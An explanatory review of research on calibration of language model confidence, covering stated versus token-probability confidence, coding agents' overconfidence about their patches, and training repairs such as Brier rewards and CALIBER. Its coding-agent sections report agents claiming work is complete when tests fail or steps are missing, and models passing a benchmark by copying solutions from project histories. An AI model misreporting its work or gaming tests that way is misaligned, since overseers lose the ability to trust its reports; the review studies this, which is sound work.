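Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the token probabilities of base and post-trained models, and also asked the same models to state their confidence. Post-training worsened the calibration of both. The researchers asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question in turn, so only a quarter of those answers were right, and a model that always stated 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. When the models stated percentages, the six base models had ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52, and the post-trained versions, in the chat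 format, had ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71. The worst of the post-trained models therefore claimed high confidence in almost any option.

Researchers suspected that a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. To test this, they showed a model a question and an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared in the model's previous message in one version and in the user's message in the other.

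Confidence was higher for the "own" answer in all six models, whichever way the researchers measured it. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of the token "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for ratings in words, from "very low" to "very high".

This suggests a simple fix: a developer can copy the model's answer into a user message before asking about it. ECE fell by an average of 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 for the three methods. The paper's headline claim that calibration improves "by up to 26%" appears to come from the last figure, so the 26% would mean 26 percentage points, averaged over models. Results for individual models ranged from no real change (0.002) to a fall of 0.436.

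But three-quarters of the rated answers were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every answer will improve ECE on this test. For both percentages and ratings in words, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as average confidence did, as it would if confidence had dropped for all answers. In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it chose. Qwen3 (30B) chose correctly on 83% of these questions, and moving the answer lowered its stated percentages by 35 points on average. If it normally states close to 100% for the answers it chooses, the same drop would leave it at around 65%, almost 20 points below its accuracy. A developer should therefore test the repair on answers the model chose, and check whether it makes the model better at rating right answers above wrong ones.

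When Michael and colleagues tested models on HaluEval, their prompt told each model that it had written the supplied answer itself, although it hadn't. Some of the 17 points of overconfidence on that test may have come from the prompt.

Models can also favour their own answers when they aren't told who wrote them. In Kim and Kang's *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, a model that had got a question wrong gave its own answer 4 points more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer. This may be because a model gives high confidence to any answer that matches its own, whoever wrote it. That can't explain the result from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who compared identical answers and changed only the message in which the answer appeared.

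### Rewording the request

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and tried seven ways of asking for its confidence. They changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"), and whether the model gave a number or picked a phrase such as "almost certain". An operator who changes "how certain are you?" to "how confident are you?" would not expect a different number.

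In one example, GPT-4o's stated confidence in a single answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, depending on how the researchers asked for it. That case is extreme, but across nine models, stated confidence was more sensitive to rewording than the other four methods they tested. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers varied the scale and format only for stated confidence. For the other methods, they reworded the instruction to answer the question. Stated confidence was less sensitive to rewording in larger models such as GPT-4o than in small ones.

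A model's stated confidence can stay nearly the same even when its answer changes. When asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave several incompatible answers, including drama and reggae, with stated confidences between 0.85 and 0.95. Kim and Kang found a similar problem in five smaller models. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave the correct answer less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same confidence in 46%.

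Confidence scores can do well on the usual measures and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and gave every answer a score equal to the chance that an answer to that question is right. The scores had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, better than most of the real results in this section, but answers to the same question always got the same score.

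Users often see phrases instead of numbers, and a phrase can be useful even if people disagree about what it means, as long as the model uses it consistently. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a phrase's meaning as the percentage of answers containing it that are correct. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase meant 65% for that set.

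They built such a dictionary for seven models on each of seven question sets. On new questions from the same set, the dictionaries had an average ECE of 8.2%, compared with 16.6% for percentages the models stated directly. Part of that advantage comes from the labelled examples used to build the dictionaries, which the stated percentages didn't use. When the dictionaries were applied to a different question set, their ECE rose to 17.7% and the advantage disappeared.

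The phrases' ranking by accuracy also changed between question sets. If a model's "pretty sure" answers are right more often than its "likely" answers on one set, the same should hold on another. But the average rank correlation between sets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time, and the best model reached 0.37. How often answers with a given phrase were right depended heavily on how hard the questions were. Models kept using the phrase as the questions became harder, and fewer of those answers were right. More accurate models used their phrases more consistently, although this pattern is tentative because there were only seven models.

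### Comparing stated confidence with token probability

A developer with access to token probabilities might prefer them to stated percentages, given the problems with the latter. Published comparisons of the two disagree, and Kim and Kang suspected that this is partly because of how researchers read the token probability, which depends on the text before the answer.

Kim and Kang asked five open-weight models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Pairing each model with four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU) gave 20 settings of around a thousand questions each. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade as correct or incorrect fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different texts. These included the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, and a bare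 prompt with just the question followed by "Answer:".

They defined the gap between the two scores as

$$g = \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{stated}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{token}},$$

so a positive gap means that token probability is better calibrated. After the bare prompt, the average size of the gap was 0.304. Switching to the original prompt moved it by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. In 8 of the 20 settings, the better score changed from one to the other, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie in both cases.

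This happened because the token scores shifted overall. Averaged over settings, the score was 0.149 after the bare prompt and 0.732 after the original prompt. Suppose for simplicity that a model's stated confidence is 0.85 and that it gives every answer the same score, so that ECE is the distance between score and accuracy.

| Accuracy | Stated confidence (0.85) | Token score, bare prompt (0.149) | Token score, original prompt (0.732) |
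|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | off by 0.15 | off by 0.55 | off by 0.03 |
| 30% | off by 0.55 | off by 0.15 | off by 0.43 |

At 70% accuracy, stated confidence does better after the bare prompt, and token probability does better after the original prompt. At 30% accuracy, token probability does better after both prompts, but by very different margins. Neither result is much evidence of how well the model's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

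Changing the prompt changed the order of the token probabilities as well as their level. Their average AUROC, which depends only on order, rose from 0.568 after the bare prompt to 0.757 after the original one, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Two researchers studying the same answers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probability ranks them better, depending on the prompt.

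Most of the shift came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. The instruction probably matters because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word reply is improbable even when it is right. When Kim and Kang started from the prompt with the short-guess instruction, switching to the original prompt moved the gap by only 0.113 in ECE, and the winner did not clearly change in any setting. The headline figures therefore depend on treating a bare question as the starting point. The shift was also small for most models when they picked a letter from a list of options.

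The shift appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The study covers only short English answers given without prior reasoning, not the long tasks that coding agents carry out.

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for anyone who publishes such a comparison. The right-hand column gives the effect they measured for each item.

| What to report | Effect in the study |
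|---|---|
| The prompt and settings that produced the answer | An answer scored 0.187 higher after the original prompt if that prompt had produced it |
| That the token score and the verdict both refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead moved the ECE gap by 0.224 after the original prompt |
| The full text before the answer when reading its probability | Moved the ECE gap by 0.287 |
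| How token probabilities are combined | Moved it by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| The rule for marking answers correct, and the answer format | Requiring an exact match moved it by 0.181 after the bare prompt and 0.005 after the original |
| A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE | On average, ECE favoured token probability after the bare prompt, while AUROC favoured stated confidence |
| How ECE was estimated, including the bins | Moved it by at most 0.027 |
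| Confidence intervals, naming a winner only if they exclude a tie | Of 13 apparent reversals in AUROC, 8 held up |
| For a supplied answer, its source and exact wording | Two correct forms of one answer differed by 0.114 in stated confidence |

Detector researchers had a similar dispute over which score threshold to use when measuring calibration, and the ranking of methods also depended on that choice.

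The checklist also matters to an operator who isn't comparing methods. If she sets a threshold of 0.5 on token scores read after one prompt and a colleague later rewrites the prompt, the same answers may nearly all pass or nearly all fail. Kim and Kang advise setting the threshold under the prompt the system will use. If the system checks answers written by someone else, they advise calibrating the threshold on answers from that source, because a threshold set on the model's own answers doesn't transfer to them.

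## Coding agents that estimate their own success

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, often for dozens of steps on one job. Its output is a patch, a set of changes to a program. A patch has no short answer whose token probability a user could read, and repeating the whole job ten times to see whether the results agree takes a lot of computation. A user can instead ask a model how likely the patch is to work. The percentages that models stated were too high on many single questions, and they exceed the actual success rate by much more on coding jobs.

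*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from the history of real software projects. The average task requires changing 107 lines across about four files, and a patch counts as working if it passes hidden tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks.

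A fresh copy of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success before, during and after the work. It saw the task and the existing code beforehand, the agent's steps so far during the work, and the finished patch afterwards. The copy had read-only access throughout so that it couldn't look up the test results.

| Estimates after the work | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
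| Average estimate | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| ECE | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The AUROC figures are close to 0.5, the value expected from chance, but they are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks with 22 to 35 successes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. The agents' estimates may therefore be useless or modestly useful for ranking patches. The overconfidence, however, is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

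Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made afterward for all three models (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), even though the estimating model had less information. None of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the model from what makes the task hard. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

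### Lower estimates or better ones

When the same team instead told the models to look for bugs in the finished patch before estimating their success, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

This could happen in two ways. The search for bugs might turn up real faults, which would lower the estimates mainly for patches that fail. Or the instruction might simply make the model lower its estimates for every patch. When most patches fail, that alone improves ECE, as it may have done when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved a model's answers into the user's message.

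Kaddour and colleagues separated these by comparing how far the estimates fell for working and for failing patches.

| | Average fall, working patches | Average fall, failing patches | AUROC, ordinary → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the instruction to look for bugs lowered all the estimates by about the same amount and added no information. A developer could have got the same improvement by subtracting a fixed amount from the ordinary review's estimates. The bug-finding review also took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further on failing patches than on working ones, as expected if the reviews found real faults, but these differences could also be due to chance (p =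 0.18 and 0.09). In one failing patch, a one-line fix for a library catalogue, the ordinary review estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding review found that a later function would still drop the new field, and estimated 25%.

Lowering all of a model's estimates can improve its decisions if the estimates already tend to be higher for tasks it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for wrong code. Each model could do half of the contracts, so accepting all of them earned nothing on average. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates a little, began declining about half of the contracts and made a profit, although its AUROC didn't improve. GPT-4.1 stayed just as confident and roughly broke even.

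### An ECE of 0.01

Since the bug-finding instruction only shifted GPT's estimates, Kaddour and colleagues compared it with Platt scaling, the two-number correction described earlier. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, but a low ECE alone doesn't show that the problem was solved.

Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores, so AUROC stays at 0.58. A calibrated score that barely separates working patches from failing ones has to stay close to the average success rate. If the raw scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 puts about two-thirds of the corrected scores between 0.29 and 0.41, and none near 0.9. Giving every patch a score of 35% would work almost as well, as with the flat score of 0.88 in the first section.

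The paper also doesn't state whether the correction was fitted and tested on different tasks. When the tasks are the same, Platt scaling automatically makes the average score match the success rate. If the scores are all nearly the same, that match alone brings ECE close to zero.

Suppose a company moves the agent and its corrected score to a harder codebase, where only 10% of patches work but the raw estimates look the same. The scores still average 0.35, so a manager expects 350 working patches out of 1,000 and gets 100. ECE rises to about 0.25, but AUROC can stay at 0.58. The Brier score improves, from about 0.23 to 0.15 if every score is 0.35, because low scores are closer to the truth when most patches fail. A manager who tracked only AUROC and the Brier score would miss the overestimate.

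Raw estimates might fall on harder tasks, which would reduce the error of a correction fitted on easier ones. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of success before tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Between an easier benchmark and a harder one, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell from 42% to 22%, but its overconfidence grew only from 38 to 41 points, so its estimates must have fallen by about 17 points. For the much stronger GLM-5.2, success fell from 73% to 62% and overconfidence grew from 13 to 15 points. A correction fitted on the easier benchmark would have been off by a few points on the harder one, not by 25. But the models made these estimates before the work. In Kaddour and colleagues' data, estimates for finished patches hardly differed between tasks the agent solved and tasks it didn't,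 so they are less likely to fall as much as the success rate on a harder codebase.

### Confidence while the agent works

An operator might hope to use an agent's estimates of its own success to stop a failing job early. Kaddour and colleagues collected these estimates when the agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, then rose to 61% once the patch was finished. GPT's average fell from 67% to 47%.

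The falling estimates were no use as a warning of failure, because they fell on successful jobs too. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points on jobs that succeeded and 38 on jobs that failed. An operator who stopped every job below 30% would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

Barkan and colleagues saw confidence move the other way. They gave ten models, including versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet, 499 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. After each command, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, because their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they would solve, then dropped below its starting value as their confidence gradually rose on tasks they would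 fail. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at estimating their success than the rest.

The studies' results may point in opposite directions because Barkan and colleagues asked the model that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to judge the record. This is a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

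### Broken tasks in the benchmark

All the SWE-bench Pro figures depend on hidden tests that are often wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated check, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

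Some benchmark faults make agents look worse than they are. Overly strict tests reject working patches that differ from the original in irrelevant details, and vague task descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce. Other tests check too little, so incomplete patches pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The remaining fault is a misleading description, which points the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

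If Kaddour and colleagues' sample is typical, about 30 of their 100 tasks are broken. The table shows how much that could matter if every broken task ended in failure.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Measured success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Success on the 70 sound tasks | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Success on all 100 if the 30 rejected patches were really correct | 65% | 52% | 57% |

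Leaving out the broken tasks would cut the overconfidence to 23, 46 and 22 points, assuming the average estimates stayed the same. In the last row, it nearly disappears for GPT and Claude, but that row is far too generous because it assumes that the agents solved every broken task correctly and the tests rejected every solution. That can't be true of newer models. According to OpenAI, the best of them pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so if only 70% are sound, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some passes may not reflect skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

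Wrong labels also pull AUROC towards 0.5, because some correct patches are counted as failures. Even in the extreme case, the correction is modest. If the 30 rejected patches had received estimates like those of other correct patches, the true AUROC would be about 0.65 for GPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.58 for Claude. Faulty tests could therefore explain a good part of the measured overconfidence, but little of the poor ranking.

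Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks have appeared in models' training data. Contamination raises success rates, so agents could be more overconfident on unfamiliar work than Barkan and colleagues measured.

### Agents from later in 2026

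Newer agents solve more tasks, which by itself narrows the gap between their estimates and their results. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and manual, then guess their score from 0 to 100 on hidden tests. In this preliminary part of the study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average, and their guesses were only weakly related to their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50.

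Claude Opus 5 mostly guessed too low, often by more than 10 points. But it scored about 97% in these experiments, which left hardly any room to guess too high. On one program where it and GPT-5.6 Sol both did badly, they guessed around 70%, and their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. The hard-easy effect would produce the same pattern, with guesses too low on easy tasks and too high on hard ones.

Most users never ask a coding agent to estimate its probability of success. They read its closing report, in which "done" is a claim of success. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to check a feature item by item. The agent reported all ten tasks complete, but the developer got an error when trying the feature because the database lacked a column.

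Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, measured how well such reports predict success. They gave nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 69 projects of 5 to 15 steps, where each step was a request with a budget of several hours. They compared a sample of 2,157 closing reports with the results of hidden tests. Agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of the steps they failed. Using the presence or absence of such a claim as a two-valued confidence score gives an AUROC of about 0.61, close to what Kaddour and colleagues found for older models that gave their confidence as percentages.

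| | Steps that failed | Failed among those reported complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

When Opus 5.5 reports no problems, that is evidence that the work succeeded, though a quarter of the steps covered by such reports still fail. The same report from Grok 4.7 is almost no evidence of success. An operator who switches models can't assume that the new model's reports are as reliable as the old one's.

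The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

### Signing off finished work

Suppose a company released every patch estimated to have at least a 70% chance of working. Across the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, 72% of failing patches received an estimate that high in ordinary reviews. With 84 working patches and 216 failing ones, the company would release about 156 failing patches. Even if it also released every working patch, 65% of its releases would be broken. In bug-finding reviews, 45% of failing patches received an estimate of at least 70%, so 54% of releases would still be broken. Some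 of the patches counted as failing were presumably good ones that faulty tests rejected, but no plausible correction for this would make the release rule acceptable.

Asking several models doesn't fix the overconfidence. Before work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those unanimous predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Having a different model review the patch doesn't help much either. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT gave Gemini's patches lower estimates than its own, while Gemini gave GPT's patches higher ones, and the estimates were too high for every combination of models.

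A good AUROC across many tasks would not be enough either. Scores can rank well by tracking only how hard each task is, as in Xia and colleagues' simulation, but the person signing off needs to know whether this attempt worked. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict its success in text-based games. The model's predictions at the first step could identify the tasks it would fail, but distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task was harder.

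Suvarna and colleagues tested that ability. They collected 32 of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts at each task and had models pick the one most likely to have worked. On the easier benchmark, a random pick succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge's picks would have succeeded 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's picks succeeded 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. On one task with a single successful attempt, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 as successes, while GLM-5.2 identified the successful one. Stronger models can therefore judge individual attempts to some extent, at least when they can read the full record of commands and results.

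Outside checks are more useful than an agent's estimate of its own success. Zeng and colleagues found that successful runs differed from failed ones mainly in what the agent tested its work against. If an agent misreads a specification, it writes tests with the same mistake, and its code passes them. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Opus 5.5 built an independent test suite and fixed the bugs it exposed. Gemini 4 Argon tested only against one existing program, and failed. A sign-off based on an independent test suite needs no confidence score, though the suite can have gaps, as SWE-bench Pro shows.

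An agent's admission that something is missing deserves more weight than its claim to have finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, up to 13% of such admissions could still be wrong. But a false admission leads to an unnecessary review, while a false claim of success can put a broken patch into use. A company can therefore block a release when an agent reports a problem, without treating a report of success as approval.

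## Attempts to repair language model confidence

Most questions people ask a language model come without a test suite, so developers have tried to repair the model's confidence scores. They can recalibrate the finished model's scores using questions with known answers. They can change the training, for example by rewarding accurate percentages during reinforcement learning. Or they can check how consistently the model answers the same question, which doesn't require known answers.

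Most of these repairs bring ECE close to zero on questions like those the developer used to fit them, but the improvement is harder to keep on other questions.

### Temperature scaling with the wrong questions

A developer needs labelled examples to set the temperature in temperature scaling. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of examples matters in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They tested the token probabilities of four open-weight assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all poorly calibrated after post-training, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge. They set the temperature once on questions from the same collections and once on Alpaca, a general set of questions and answers.

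Llama 3.1 had an ECE of 0.178 without correction. The temperature fitted on matching questions lowered it to 0.022, but the one fitted on Alpaca raised it to 0.251. The Alpaca temperature also worsened Vicuna's calibration, though it improved OLMo 2's and Mistral's. On average, the Alpaca temperature barely changed the four models' ECE, which went from 0.171 to 0.170.

For camera detectors, a correction fitted in clear weather also worked in fog, but the streets, cameras and objects were the same in both conditions, whereas Alpaca and a multiple-choice exam differ in subject and answer format.

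Jin and colleagues propose moving the correction into training, with one optimisation problem nested inside another (hence "bilevel"). The inner problem fine-tunes the model on questions with answers. The outer problem adjusts the loss for that fine-tuning so that the model spreads its probability more widely on held-out questions. The measure of spread is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c.$$

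If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. If each option gets 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum. Computing entropy does not require the correct answers, so the outer problem needs no labels. The inner problem keeps the model from having low confidence on every question.

After training on Alpaca, the four models had an average ECE of 0.078 on the multiple-choice questions, less than half the untreated figure. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. When Jin and colleagues trained on the multiple-choice questions themselves, the bilevel method had an ECE of 0.138, compared with 0.042 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling, which is also simpler, is therefore the better choice for a developer who has matching questions.

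Raising entropy can only lower a model's confidence, not raise it. That suits overconfident models, but the same models can be underconfident on easy questions, as many were on SAT reading passages, and lowering their confidence there would make their calibration worse.

The bilevel method helped less with free-form answers. Models trained with it on PopQA, a set of factual questions, had an average error in sampled confidence of 0.067 on another set, TriviaQA, compared with 0.085 for untreated models. The other training methods tested on this task all increased the average error.

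### A reward for truthful percentages

The usual reward in reinforcement learning takes no account of how sure the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after answering and subtracted a penalty, the Brier score for that single answer. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

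Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The average reward is then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[R] &= p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr]\\ &= p^2 - (q-p)^2.\end{aligned}$$

The second line is largest when q = p, so the model scores highest on average by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average and stating 100% scores 0.20. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y, not its square, the model would score highest on that answer by stating 100%.

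Once q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The penalty alone would not ensure this, because a model could give an answer certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and incur no penalty. Under the full reward, that strategy earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average.

Not every proper scoring rule removes the incentive to give a wrong answer deliberately. Under the logarithmic score, a common alternative, an honest 60% confidence incurs an average penalty of 0.67, which leaves an average reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer would then score higher. Damani and colleagues show that scores with an upper limit on the penalty, such as the Brier score, can avoid this problem.

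The calculation shows which behaviour earns the most reward on the training questions. It does not show how the model will behave on other kinds of questions, where it has never been penalised for giving a false percentage.

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. With the ordinary reward, it got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as a model with equal accuracy that always stated 100% confidence. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.1%, ECE fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69.

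Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a percentage only lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty reached 0.09 even without such an analysis.

On six other question sets, including science, mathematics and trivia, the average ECE was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the penalty, which was still seven times as high as on HotpotQA. AUROC hardly changed (0.68), so the percentages still ranked answers about as well but no longer matched the success rate. The lidar detector's threshold failed in rain in much the same way. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar questions often remains high, and that the model may be highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question.

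They also trained a second language model to judge whether the first one's answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other questions. A much simpler classifier, which read the first model's internal activity, had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the others. Both judges looked almost as good as the new reward on familiar questions, but the simple classifier lost most of its benefit on unfamiliar ones.

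### One percentage before reasoning and one after

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence as a percentage before and after it reasons. The first percentage should estimate how often the model solves problems like this one, and the second how likely this particular answer is to be right. If six of ten attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first percentage is 0.6 in all ten attempts, while the target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other four. Training penalises the squared difference between each percentage and its target, alongside the usual reward for a correct answer.

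The researchers, from Cohere Labs, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested the second percentage on mathematics, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For comparison, they also trained the same models with the ordinary reward and with the Brier reward from Damani and colleagues.

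| ECE | Ordinary reward | Brier reward | CALIBER | Accuracy with CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 78% |
| GPQA, 7B | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 38% |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 63% |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 5% |
| Mathematics, 30B | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 82% |
| GPQA, 30B | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 58% |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 57% |
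| SimpleQA, 30B | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 5% |

Every method looks slightly better on the mathematics problems than it should, because the researchers used the same 1,000 test problems to choose which saved version of each model to keep. They did not use the other three collections to make this choice.

CALIBER is weakest on SimpleQA, where the smaller model had an ECE of 0.296 and an accuracy of 5%, so its average stated confidence could be as high as 35%. With the larger model, a rival reward that mixes the two targets had a lower ECE than CALIBER (0.374), but was worse at ranking answers (AUROC 0.60 compared with 0.67). Training with CALIBER taught the models to lower their confidence on hard mathematics, and they also lowered it on obscure facts, but by far too little.

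The smaller model's good ECE on GPQA may also be misleading. Its AUROC there was only 0.585, and its Brier score of 0.246 was worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by stating 38% for every answer. The larger model's percentages were informative on GPQA, with an AUROC of 0.731 and a Brier score of 0.205, compared with 0.244 for stating 58% every time.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets to check whether it mattered which was used at which moment. For the smaller model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE on mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028). But its ECE was higher on SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296), and it was also worse on GPQA and TriviaQA. A developer who chose between the versions by ECE on mathematics would have picked the one that transferred worse.

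### Agreement instead of correct answers

Rewards and temperature scaling both need questions with known answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) replaces the known answers with a second attempt by the model. The developer has the model answer each question twice and records only whether the answers agree. One comparison is weak evidence, so the method pools comparisons from many questions. If answers with a token probability of about 0.9 agree with a second attempt 70% of the time, their corrected score is 0.7. Isotonic regression fits this correction, after which the model answers each new question only once.

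The resulting score estimates agreement, which can differ from correctness. Let C be the corrected score, Z be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S be the chance that another attempt gives the same answer. Then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|.$$

The first term on the right is the error in predicting agreement. Zollo and colleagues prove that its average over new questions shrinks towards zero as the developer adds calibration questions, whatever the distribution of those questions. No theorem limits the second term, which is the gap between agreement and correctness. For example, if a model always names Boris Johnson as the current prime minister, its answers agree perfectly but are wrong.

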